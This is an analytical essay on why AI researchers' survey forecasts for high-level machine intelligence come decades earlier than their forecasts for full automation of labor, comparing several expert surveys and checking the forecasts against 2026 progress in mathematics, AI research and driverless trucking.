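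Expertise does not seem to prevent this kind of mistake. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned professional analysts at a forecasting congress. One group judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. Another judged how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. The second event is a special case of the first, yet the analysts gave it more than three times the probability.

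AI researchers have made a similar mistake in this survey. AI Impacts randomly gave some respondents a question about the chance that AI advances cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and gave others a question about the chance that "human inability to control" AI systems does so. Every case of the second is a case of the first, so the second cannot be more likely. Yet Grace and colleagues' preprint reports higher estimates for the second. In 2023 the mean was 16.2% for the broad question (1,321 people) and 19.4% for the narrow one (661 people), and the medians were 5% and 10%. The difference between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, and the smaller 2022 samples differ in the same direction. Naming a specific route to disaster apparently made disaster seem more likely. The three-point difference is small next to the 22 points between HLMI and FAOL at 20 years,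 but these two questions differed by only a few words, whereas the FAOL group answered a whole series of questions.

Spelling out hard cases can also explain the part of the gap that physical work cannot, which is the later date for automating AI researchers than for HLMI. If people give a hard case its full weight only when somebody names it, then naming "AI researcher" is enough to produce the later date. A narrow reading of "task" would produce it too, so we can't tell from this result which explanation is right.

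#### Which answer is the distorted one

The job questions may have led the FAOL group to answer more carefully, by analogy with a finding in psychology. In *If You Don't Want to Be Late, Enumerate* (2004), Justin Kruger and Matt Evans asked people how long tasks such as their holiday shopping would take. Those who first listed the steps gave longer estimates, which reduced the usual overoptimism. This finding does not support the view that the job questions spoiled the FAOL answers and that the HLMI date is what researchers really think.

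But a list of jobs can also mislead respondents. To answer the last-occupation question, they have to think of the job in the whole economy that is hardest to automate. They will often know little about that job, so they could easily misjudge the difficulty in either direction. The wording "among the final ones" also suggests that automation will be drawn out, with some jobs lagging behind others. So the job questions probably explain a good part of the gap, but they don't show which of the two dates to believe.

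### Whether the HLMI group saw easier examples

The HLMI group might have taken the specific tasks that respondents were asked about as examples. Most of these tasks are fairly modest, such as transcribing speech or playing Angry Birds, and someone who had just predicted when AI would be able to do four of them might take "every task" to mean every task of that kind.

The tasks cannot explain the gap in 2016 or 2022 because they came too late in the survey. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* and its 2022 questionnaire both have the HLMI and job questions under the heading "1 of 7" and the tasks under "5 of 7", so the HLMI group apparently answered without seeing any examples.

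After AI Impacts changed the order of the questions, some respondents in 2023 may have seen the tasks before the HLMI question. If seeing easy tasks first had led them to give earlier HLMI dates, the gap should have grown that year, other things being equal. Instead, it shrank in the aggregate forecasts, and in the raw medians it was the same as in 2016.

An online commentator on the survey has proposed a better check. Each respondent was given four tasks at random, so an analyst can compare the HLMI dates of respondents who got hard tasks with the dates of those who got easy ones. If examples shape what people mean by "every task", the respondents with hard tasks should give later dates.

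The 2023 survey is well suited to this. If every task was equally likely to come up, the chance of drawing none of the six that respondents put more than ten years away was

(33 × 32 × 31 × 30) / (39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ≈ 50%.

The draw therefore split respondents almost exactly in half. Among the HLMI respondents who gave probabilities, the standard error of the difference between the halves at 20 years would be less than 4 percentage points, so an effect a third as large as the 22-point gap would probably show up. The earlier surveys can serve as a control, because people saw the tasks after the HLMI question and the tasks cannot have affected their answers to it. The same comparison on those data should find no difference.

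AI Impacts has put the anonymized 2023 responses online, and in December 2024 it announced open-source code for analyzing them. Nobody appears to have published this comparison, and it would test only the HLMI half of the explanation. Everyone in the FAOL group estimated dates for automating the same four jobs, so the existing data contain no random variation that could show how asking about those jobs affected the answers.

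### Adoption read for feasibility

"Full automation of labor" sounds like it describes an economy in which nobody works. A respondent who pictured that would allow time for firms to buy the machines, regulators to approve them and unions to accept them, and could easily give a date decades later than a colleague who thought only about what machines can do.

The wording makes this misreading somewhat more likely, and Grace and colleagues suggested it in their preprint alongside the physical one. In the fixed-years framing, the HLMI group estimates the probability that HLMI "exists" by a certain date, while the FAOL group estimates the probability that full automation of labor "will happen". Machines that could do every job might exist only in a laboratory, but respondents could take "will happen" to mean that workplaces have adopted them. The FAOL definition also lacks its own reminder to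 think about feasibility. The fairly steady lag between the raw medians in 2023 would also fit a delay for adoption.

But the dates for single jobs make the adoption reading hard to defend. The FAOL question comes just after the last-occupation question, which includes a reminder about feasibility. If the word "labor" made people think about adoption, their FAOL dates should be clearly later than the dates they had just given for the last job to be automated. In 2016 the two sets of medians were almost identical, so the switch to "full automation of labor" added almost no time.

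The misreading could still explain the gap if people were thinking about adoption for the hardest job too, despite the reminder. But then they would presumably have been thinking about adoption for the four named jobs in the same block. The 2016 group gave truck drivers a 90% chance of being fully automatable within 20 years. That is optimistic as a forecast of what machines could do, and would be far more so as a forecast that no human truck drivers would be left by then. It is hard to believe that people who gave that answer were allowing for delays from regulators and unions. They would have had to consider feasibility for truck drivers and then switch to adoption for the hardest job, the one question that included a reminder not to.

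Some respondents surely misread the question, and AI Impacts may be able to tell how many. The AI Impacts printout shows that the survey software gave about a tenth of respondents, chosen at random, a box for comments on how they had interpreted the question. The software also recorded when people submitted each page. If carelessness led people to think of adoption, those who hurried through the page should have given later dates. Neither a count of such comments nor a comparison of fast and slow respondents seems to have been published.

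### The assumption that science continues

The missing instruction about undisturbed science is the difference between the two blocks of questions whose effect is easiest to bound with arithmetic.

Take one respondent. Let q be their probability that no major disruption occurs in the next 20 years, H their probability of HLMI within 20 years if none occurs, and L their overall probability of FAOL within 20 years. One way to get FAOL is for science to continue undisturbed and for HLMI to arrive. If HLMI implies FAOL, then

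L ≥ qH, and so q ≤ L/H.

Putting in the 2023 means of 12.3% for FAOL and 34.7% for HLMI gives

q ≤ 12.3/34.7 ≈ 35%.

For the missing clause to explain the whole difference at 20 years, respondents would have to think a major disruption to science is at least 65% likely by 2043. To explain the difference between the 10-year means (6.0% and 18.3%), they would have to think it is at least 67% likely by 2033, or about a one in ten chance every year.

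The bound applies to individuals, and applying it to group means requires an extra assumption. If people's views about disruption are unrelated to their views about HLMI, 35% is an upper limit on the plain average of q. If the two are related, 35% is an upper limit on an average weighted by the probability each person gives to HLMI. The plain average could then be higher, because someone who gives HLMI no chance within 20 years can hold any view about disruption without affecting the weighted average. The people who expect HLMI soon would still need to think, on the whole, that science will probably be derailed first.

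Few researchers are likely to expect a disruption severe enough to hold back AI for decades. The COVID pandemic did not come close to doing so. A catastrophe caused by AI would be severe enough, but the median respondent gave extremely bad outcomes from HLMI only a 5% probability.

The FAOL group's other answers do not suggest that they expected a collapse either. The questions about single jobs also lack the clause, yet the median respondent in 2023 gave retail salespeople a 90% chance of becoming automatable within 50 years. That is difficult to reconcile with a 65% chance of disaster in the first 20 of those years, unless respondents expected retail sales to become automatable before the disaster.

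A more ordinary level of pessimism has little effect. If respondents saw a 10% chance of a major disruption within 20 years, and assumed it would rule out full automation in that time, a mean of 34.7% would fall to about 31%. That accounts for 3.5 of the 22 percentage points. The real contribution is probably smaller, because this estimate assumes that respondents who had never seen the instruction noticed it was missing and thought about disasters unprompted.

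### Reluctance to accept full automation

One reader of the survey's results suspected that respondents who resist the thought of AI taking over may also have given later FAOL dates. On this view, many people think of AI as a tool that somebody controls. When they have to say when AI will take over, they give a distant date to avoid admitting that it could happen.

The reader also argues that the delay itself makes no sense. If a firm automated every job except the chief executive's, the chief executive would become the bottleneck, and a competitor that automated that job too would overtake the firm. This argument is about adoption, but it weakens the idea that people would hold the highest positions for long once machines could fill them.

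Reluctance can explain the gap only if it affects the FAOL group far more than the HLMI group, because HLMI covers every task, including deciding, and so implies as much of a takeover as FAOL. It may affect the FAOL group more, since that group has just estimated when its own occupation will be automated, while "high-level machine intelligence" is an abstraction that a researcher might even take as a professional goal.

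However, researchers do seem willing to consider other unpleasant possibilities. In 2023, Grace and colleagues report, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes from HLMI as bad as human extinction. In another part of the survey, respondents rated how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, and 47% chose substantial or extreme concern for one in which "near-full automation of labor" leaves most people economically powerless. This shows that many of them were willing to take the idea seriously, though not that they expected it within thirty years, since people can worry about things they consider unlikely.

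Respondents who rejected the whole idea would probably have answered "never" or 0%. Hardly anyone seems to have said "never". Of those who gave probabilities, at least 15% answered 0% even for 50 years, and some of them may have been rejecting the idea. But excluding 15% of the group for that reason would raise the mean chance of FAOL within 20 years only from 12.3% to about 14.5%, still less than half the figure for HLMI. The published answers cannot rule out a milder reluctance that made everyone's date a decade or two later, because it would not have produced answers of "never" or 0%.

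### Extrapolating from progress so far

AI Impacts' third way of estimating when human-level AI will arrive is to extrapolate from progress in each respondent's own area. This avoids most of these problems because its questions refer to neither jobs nor "every task". If a respondent has worked in an area for 5 years and thinks it has come a fifth of the way in that time, the area would need another 20 years at the same speed. The economist Robin Hanson devised the method, and AI Impacts notes that he got much longer timelines from it than people give when asked directly.

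The 2023 survey did not repeat his result, since the median projection of 19 years was close to the HLMI figure. (The formula that Grace and colleagues print gives the total time since the respondent entered the area, and they do not mention subtracting the years already worked. The median respondent had worked in their area for 5 years, so if they did not subtract, the true figure is nearer 14.)

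Grace and colleagues give reasons not to count this simply as two results for the HLMI date and one against. They point out that most respondents reported acceleration (60% said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, against 17% who said the first), so a straight line should give dates that are too late for the areas it covers. They also question what the number means, because no particular share of areas has to reach human level before AI as a whole does. Some respondents named an outcome, such as speech recognition, and others a method, such as reinforcement learning. A few successful methods could automate everything while the rest remained far from human level, and the outcomes that AI researchers study do not include all the tasks that people do.

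Another reason to give little weight to the agreement between 19 and 24 years is that HLMI requires every task, so it has to wait for the slowest necessary area, and half of the projections are later than the median. The projections are also for roughly human-level ability, whereas HLMI has to be better and cheaper. Someone who accepted the projections and believed that all the areas were needed should therefore date HLMI well after 19 years. The HLMI group's date was only five years later, so its members may have had a typical task in mind. People who weren't prompted to think of the hardest cases would be likely to do that, so the small difference fits the spelling-out explanation better than it supports the HLMI date.

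Grace and colleagues say it would be surprising if most people saw their own field reaching human level very much earlier than AI in general. The date for full automation of labor (FAOL) would imply that, with a typical area reaching human level more than seventy years before the last occupation is automated. Some especially hard jobs could explain the gap, but seventy years is a very long time for them to take.

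### The missing experiment

The questions about occupations rather than tasks also include a list of jobs, use the word "labor" and omit the clause about disruption. No published experiment seems to vary these differences one at a time, so any division of the gap among them is a judgment about plausibility. On present evidence, the list of jobs deserves the largest share, because it fits the pattern of answers best and its effect is about the size expected from laboratory studies. The missing disruption clause and respondents reading the question as one about adoption probably account for only a few years each.

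Two experiments are relevant enough to compare, and their results point in opposite directions. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 1,329 respondents how much society should prioritize research on AI safety. Everyone saw four examples of such research, and a random half saw a fifth, about bias in AI models. Grace and colleagues report that the extra example made no detectable difference (p = .56), which suggests that adding an example does not always change this population's answers.

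In the other experiment, from 2023, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates for the chance that AI causes human extinction. As AI Impacts describes it, some participants first read the odds of other rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than the other participants'. AI Impacts warns that nobody has replicated this result. The experiment also changed the examples and the answer format together, so it has the same weakness as the comparison between HLMI and FAOL.

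The questions about jobs resemble the second experiment more than the first. A fifth example in a list is easy to skim over, but FAOL respondents had to give dates or probabilities for five jobs, including one they had picked because it was hard to automate. Those numbers were fresh in their minds when they reached the question about all occupations.

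## What surveys with other wordings find

Other surveys mix the features of the HLMI and FAOL questions in different ways. Some asked about professions without requiring all of them, one left out physical work, and one asked people who build robots and people who don't the same question. The surveys also differ in sample and year, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment. But each explanation of the gap implies something about what they should have found.

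### Asking about professions

Asking about jobs does not always lead researchers to give late dates. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked 170 people working in AI when machines could do most human professions as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Grace and colleagues later used a stricter version of this definition of human-level machine intelligence.

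These dates are early partly because of who answered. Walsh points out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that the largest group, 72 people, came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, the attempt to build machines with abilities as broad as a person's. They were keener to reply than the other groups and typically expected success sooner. In January and February 2017, Walsh put the same question to 200 authors from two general AI conferences, and their median date for a 50% chance was 2061.

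Walsh's survey asked about professions, and its respondents gave the same date as the 2016 ESPAI's aggregate forecast for HLMI, which came from a question about tasks. The ESPAI ran about eight months earlier and put the automation of all occupations in 2138. Asking about professions is therefore not enough to produce a date in the 22nd century.

Walsh's respondents had also considered far more jobs than the FAOL group. A 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US employment was at risk of automation within two decades. It relied on 70 occupations that a small group of economists and machine learning researchers had labeled by hand. Walsh asked his respondents to label the same 70, ten at a time, from the easiest to classify to the hardest. The question about most professions came last. By then, the AI experts had marked an average of 31.1 of the 70 jobs as at risk.

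Listing hard-to-automate jobs should matter much more for FAOL than for Walsh's question, which required machines to do only "most" professions. A few such jobs make no difference to whether machines can do most of them. This may explain why a list of 70 jobs did not push Walsh's date beyond the ESPAI's HLMI date.

The list may still have had some effect. Walsh's AI experts gave a date 21 years later than Müller and Bostrom's respondents, who answered the same question without labeling the 70 jobs. Walsh had expected researchers outside AGI to be more cautious, which probably explains much of the difference. He also surveyed 548 readers of a news article about AI. They saw the same jobs and gave a median date of 2039, so labeling the jobs does not necessarily lead people to give a late date.

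Everyone in this survey was asked about both specific jobs and machine intelligence in general, unlike in the ESPAI. Respondents who gave later dates for machine intelligence typically marked fewer jobs as at risk. This link makes it harder to believe that researchers think of the two as separate subjects.

The survey's answer menu may have kept its dates early. Six of the eight options were dates from 2025 to 2100, and the other two were "after 2100" and "never", so respondents may have inferred that sensible answers fell by 2100. ESPAI respondents could enter any number of years.

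### Roboticists and other AI researchers

Walsh also surveyed 101 robotics experts, drawn from the fellows of a professional society for robotics and the authors at a leading robotics conference. Their answers are close to those of the AI experts:

| | AI experts | Robotics experts |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations at risk within two decades, out of 70 | 31.1 | 29.0 |
| 10% chance of machines doing most professions | 2035 | 2033 |
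| 50% chance | 2061 | 2065 |
| 90% chance | 2109 | 2118 |

The 90% dates fall after the last specific date respondents could choose, so they depend on how Walsh treated the answer "after 2100". The other figures are more reliable.

AI researchers seem to date the automation of their own job late because they know its difficulties, and roboticists might be expected to do the same for physical work. If physical work dominated experts' forecasts about jobs, roboticists should have been clearly more pessimistic than AI researchers, but they were not. Their forecast dates were four years later at 50% probability and two years earlier at 10%, and they marked about two fewer jobs as at risk.

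The difference of 2.1 jobs could easily be due to chance (p = 0.096). The published standard deviations give a standard error of about 1.3 jobs, so the 95% interval for the roboticists' count runs from roughly half a job above the AI experts' count to four and a half below it. Even at the lower end, the two groups would differ by fewer than five jobs out of 70.

The physical explanation could still be right in two ways. Machines could do most professions while robots were still bad at plumbing, so a roboticist could answer 2065 and still expect plumbers to last until 2130. The similar totals could also hide opposite views, if roboticists expected fewer manual jobs and more office jobs to be automated than other AI researchers did. Walsh reports only totals for each group, not results for single occupations, so his figures cannot rule this out. They do count against the idea that roboticists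 see a general delay of several decades that other AI researchers overlook.

### "Most", "almost every" and "every"

Small differences in a question's wording can shift forecasts by decades. In 2018, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked people at three AI conferences when AI systems would be able to automate given shares of the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median respondent expected an even chance that AI could automate 90% of these tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50 years.

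These are medians from people who gave years, so the closest figures from the 2016 ESPAI are the raw medians in the fixed-probabilities framing:

| Survey | Event | Years to a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 90% of paid tasks | 25 |
| ESPAI, 2016 | every task (HLMI) | 40 |
| Walsh's AI experts, 2017 | most professions | 44 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 99% of paid tasks | 50 |
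| ESPAI, 2016 | every occupation (FAOL) | 90 |

The HLMI date falls between the dates for 90% and 99% of tasks, although "every task", taken literally, should come after 99%. The FAOL date is well after the 99% date.

A simple curve gives an idea of the sizes involved. Suppose the share of tasks that machines still cannot do after t years is

r(t) = 10^(−t/25),

which gives 10% after 25 years and 1% after 50, matching both of Gruetzemacher's medians. After 40 years, r is about 2.5%, or one task in 40. After 90 years it is 0.025%, or one task in 4,000. On this curve, the HLMI group answered as if "every task" allowed one exception in 40, and the FAOL group as if "every occupation" allowed almost none.

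Many other curves pass through the same two points, so the one in 4,000 is only an illustration. But one would expect this pattern if the HLMI group thought about typical tasks and the FAOL group, having just named an especially hard job, thought about the last few tasks to be automated. The pattern doesn't show what those last tasks are. If they are mostly physical tasks like rewiring old houses, it also fits the physical explanation.

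In a 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked machine learning researchers when machines would be able to do "every or almost every task" that humans can do. The aggregate forecast reached 50% in 2060. The ESPAI, which requires every task, got 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022. If HLMI respondents had been basing their dates on the hardest task, allowing a few exceptions should have made the date earlier, and much earlier if Zhang's respondents were like Gruetzemacher's. The dates were almost the same. Either the ESPAI respondents were already allowing for exceptions or Zhang's respondents ignored the word "almost". In both cases, "every" in front of "task" seems to have had little effect on the forecasts.

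Researchers can also be very skeptical about a milestone that involves only mental abilities. In 2016 Oren Etzioni asked fellows of AAAI, a large AI society, when superintelligence would arrive. He defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, from social skills and general wisdom to creativity in science. According to Walsh, 80 fellows answered. None expected it within ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose "never".

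A quarter of the researchers Etzioni surveyed ruled out superintelligence, even though it doesn't require physical work, whereas hardly any FAOL respondents seem to have answered "never". This is partly because Etzioni set a higher bar and offered "never" as one of only four options. But researchers evidently can doubt that machines will ever match people at everything without thinking about manual work.

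### Leaving physical work out of the question

The most direct test of the physical explanation is to exclude physical work and see whether the late date disappears. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a question that excludes physical work. The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy, and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions.

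In April and May 2026, the institute asked LEAP about AGI, which it defined as an AI system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in "every primarily non-physical occupation", on at least 90% of that occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

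The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Given the 80% chance of that, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%). That is halfway between the 50% and 75% points, or about 2057 if the curve between them is roughly straight.

LEAP experts answered a question about every occupation in a large part of the economy, excluding physical ones. Their date was about sixty years earlier than the 2023 FAOL date of 2116 and much closer to the HLMI date of 2047. This is the strongest support for the physical explanation in any of these surveys.

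But the LEAP question differs from the FAOL question in two other ways that would also make the date earlier. It allows machines to fail at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, and Gruetzemacher's respondents thought that going from 90% to 99% would take 25 years. It also allows machines to cost more than people, which the ESPAI does not. Requiring machines to beat a professional at the 90th percentile would make the date later, but probably not by enough to offset these two differences.

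Expectations also changed between 2023 and 2026. The FAOL date moved 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, so asking the FAOL question again in 2026 might well have produced a much earlier date, even with physical work included. Experts have had reason to keep revising their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a LEAP survey from late 2025 about a benchmark of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 33% of them by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set soon after the survey closed.

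### The same people on physical and mental work

A comparison within LEAP avoids differences in sample and year. It uses a question from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents read three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030 and gave the probability that each would best match reality.

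Each scenario combines mental and physical abilities. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate one, AI can do almost all of those that would take five days, robots do the dishes as quickly as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that humans can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world.

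LEAP members answered the same question in February and March 2026. The median probability among 231 experts was 20% for the rapid scenario, a world with robots able to help in any home or factory by 2030. Two months later, the panel's forecast implied about the same probability (80% × 25% = 20%) of AGI by 2039, meaning machines that could do all non-physical occupations.

How complete the automation has to be seems to matter more to these experts than whether it needs a body. If the need for a body were the main obstacle, they should have dated the rapid scenario, which includes robots, later than AGI. That scenario involves "most" tasks and only has to be the closest of three descriptions, while AGI has to cover every non-physical occupation.

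The 20% for the rapid scenario may be a little high, because people who see three options tend to give each of them some probability. Karger and colleagues also told respondents that progress might be uneven and asked them to choose the best match on balance, so an expert who expected excellent software but clumsy robots could have chosen the rapid scenario. The comparison is therefore better evidence that completeness matters than that experts expect capable robots soon.

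Karger and colleagues also asked separately about physical work. Respondents estimated the chance that, by the end of 2030, people will be able to buy a single household robot that does at least four of five chores as well as the median human, succeeding more than 99% of the time. The chores are filling and emptying the dishwasher, doing the laundry from hamper to wardrobe, unloading groceries, cooking basic meals and vacuuming.

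Respondents to this survey were asked about both physical and mental abilities, but their answers do not show how long any delay between the two would be. A low probability that the robot arrives by 2030 would be compatible with its arrival in 2032 or in 2090. The robot's reliability requirement is also much stricter than anything in the scenarios.

LEAP has also asked about both mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* discusses its questions on when AI will help solve a Millennium Prize Problem (a famous unsolved problem in mathematics) and on the rise of autonomous vehicles. The difference between the answers would be weak evidence about how physical work in general compares with mental work, because driving is one of the easier physical jobs and a Millennium Prize Problem is among the hardest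 mental tasks.

LEAP has also devoted a wave of questions to robotics. Because it surveys the same people over time, analysts could compare each member's robotics forecasts with their AGI date. The Forecasting Research Institute does not do this in its summary of the AGI results.

### Which jobs economists expect to last

Karger and colleagues also asked about employment, which depends on adoption as well as on what machines can do. Each respondent ranked ten groups of occupations by expected change in employment between 2025 and 2030. Economists most often expected growth for personal service workers, care workers, health professionals and the armed forces. They expected declines for clerks, machine operators and assemblers.

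Most of the jobs that economists expected to grow involve both physical work and dealing with people face to face. They forecast much weaker employment in physical jobs without that contact, and most expected employment to fall in the majority of blue-collar occupations. This differs from the ESPAI, in which respondents most often named computing and science as the last job families to be automated. The economists were forecasting how many people will work in each job, so an aging population could put care workers near the top of their list even if machines could do the work.

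The longer forecasts follow a similar pattern. If the rapid scenario comes true, the median economist expects blue-collar jobs to fall from 13% of the labor force to 8% by 2050, white-collar jobs to stay at about 20%, and care and service jobs to grow from 46% to 57%. The rapid scenario already assumes capable robots, so these forecasts don't show when economists expect such robots to arrive or whether they expect office work to outlast construction work. Karger and colleagues also defined the categories by industry, so an accountant at a steelworks counts as blue-collar.

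The forecasts are more useful for judging whether some FAOL respondents were thinking about adoption. In the rapid scenario, machines surpass people at most tasks by 2030 and do those tasks as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Even then, the median economist expects 55% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62% now and 59% in 2050 if AI progress is slow. The median AI expert expects 54%. The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth despite rapid progress was that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did.

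Anyone who thinks this way and reads FAOL as a question about adoption could easily add seventy years to the HLMI date, so the adoption explanation can account for the size of the gap. The early dates that ESPAI respondents gave for jobs such as truck driver still count against it.

The design of Karger's survey may also have helped respondents separate capability from adoption. The instructions explained that the scenarios describe capabilities, and that regulation, social norms or difficulties with integration could delay their use. Respondents then forecast growth and employment separately, so they could express doubts about adoption in those forecasts. The average economist gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress by 2030, while the median economist expected the economy to grow by only 2.5% a year. FAOL respondents could express any such doubts only through the single date they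 gave.

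## How the forecast jobs and tasks stand in late 2026

Physical work probably explains only a small part of the answers that researchers gave in 2023, but it may still be the last work that machines learn to do, since how people read a survey question is separate from what machines can do. The forecasts for the jobs and tasks that AI Impacts asked about can now be checked against three years of events.

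Forecasts about tasks are easier to check than forecasts about occupations. A task counts as feasible if a leading lab could build a system to do it within a year, so a single success is enough to show that it is. A task that no system has done may still be feasible, because labs may not have tried it. For an occupation, machines also have to be cheaper than people, and hardly anyone publishes the costs that would show this.

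### Mathematics

Respondents in 2023 predicted that AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics in 2050, three years after their date for HLMI. Those dates are inconsistent, because HLMI includes every task. AI solved several such problems in 2026, about 24 years earlier than forecast, and HLMI has not arrived.

The most famous of them is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on November 20 that he had proved it with Claude, the company's AI model. Williams reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026). Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several proof-checkers the next day and confirmed it.

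The survey asked for slightly more than a proof, though, because the machine is given a list of famous problems and has to solve one "without more input from humans". Alpöge gave Claude a lot of input. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he chose the direction of the search, starting with an easier setting and then moving to another in which he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a key suggestion towards the end. On a strict reading, this collaboration doesn't meet the survey's condition.

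Another result comes closer to the survey's wording. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes six papers, dated December 4, in which an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The model constructed "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, and the main result has a Lean proof. In September, OpenAI had also released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Williams reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on the same day as the Riemann proof. With so many results in one autumn, it would be pedantic to deny that a leading lab could now meet the survey's standard within a year.

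Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems fit for top journals, including coming up with the theorems. Respondents expected this in 2045, five years sooner than the other mathematical task, but it is now harder to judge. AI can clearly do the proving. However, people posed the Riemann, Poincaré and Navier-Stokes problems long ago, so these results provide little evidence about whether a machine can find questions worth answering.

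AI also did some of the easier mental tasks well before the forecast dates. In November 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, a math competition for university students. The best human score that year was 90. In August 2025, the finalists' systems in a contest run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, found 54 planted flaws in open-source software and patched 43 of them without human help. They also found some real flaws. Of the 33 tasks that respondents expected within ten years, finding and patching a security flaw had the latest forecast date, after folding laundry, assembling LEGO and winning a street race on two legs.

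Most of the other tasks on that list involve text, sound or pictures, such as transcribing speech or writing a history essay, and AI can do nearly all of them. The doubtful ones mostly require learning from very little experience. One is beating the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played. Grace and colleagues told respondents that AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. Labs have had little reason to try this since, which may be why there is no result.

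### AI research

The 2023 respondents expected machines to replace AI researchers sometime between 2053 and 2116. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

This is well short of the survey's standard. Claude worked under human supervision, so it was not "unaided", and people still led about three quarters of the work. Anthropic also used its own models' ratings to get the figure, and a company may be generous in crediting its model with leading a project. But generous scoring alone can't easily explain the change over six months, unless the scoring became much more generous in that time.

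METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

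A rough extrapolation of this trend fits the forecast badly. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 74 times as long as 27 hours, so reaching it would take a little over six doublings. If each doubling took 3.6 months, models would reach year-long tasks in the autumn of 2028. If each took ten times as long, they would get there in about 2045, still eight years before the earliest date for replacing AI researchers that is consistent with the 2023 answers.

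A year-long horizon would still not mean that a model could replace a researcher. The horizon is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. A researcher who failed at half of her projects might be doing well, but she would be expected to notice which ones had failed. METR also measures the horizon on tasks with checkable answers, which much of a researcher's work does not have, although it finds that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

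The smaller research tasks in the survey are further along. Respondents expected AI to be able to run a machine learning study and write it up for a leading conference in 2042. In 2025, ACL, a leading conference on language processing, accepted a paper by the startup Intology's AI system Zochi into its main program. People had helped with the figures and formatting. Models that can work through several days of coding should also already be able to replicate many published studies.

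### Trucks

Truck driving is the surveyed physical occupation that machines have come closest to taking over.

Aurora Innovation, an American company, runs freight trucks in Texas with no driver. Fung (2026), in *The Most Polite Trucker in America Is a Driverless 18-Wheeler*, describes them on the 240 miles of busy interstate between Dallas and Houston, letting cars merge and changing lanes for a truck stopped on the shoulder. They can't honk on their own. In late 2025 the company opened a second route, the 600 miles from Fort Worth to El Paso. Trucking Dive notes that human drivers, who have to rest after 11 hours at the wheel, struggle to finish that trip in one day.

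For some of this time, the driverless trucks carried an observer. Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) says that a partner had asked for the observer, that the next fleet would run without one, and that the company aimed to end the year with more than 200 driverless trucks across the southern United States. Aurora launched the new trucks in July. Roush, which outfits them, hoped to reach a rate of 1,000 a year by December, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026).

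Other companies are behind. Kodiak had not yet started driverless long-haul service in September. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reports that the company considered its safety case 93% complete and planned to begin by the end of the year. In August, Aurora and Kodiak received California's first permits for testing autonomous trucks. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) adds that the Teamsters union had sued days earlier to have the rules repealed. The lawsuit could keep human drivers in trucks for years, but it concerns adoption, which the survey's question does not cover.

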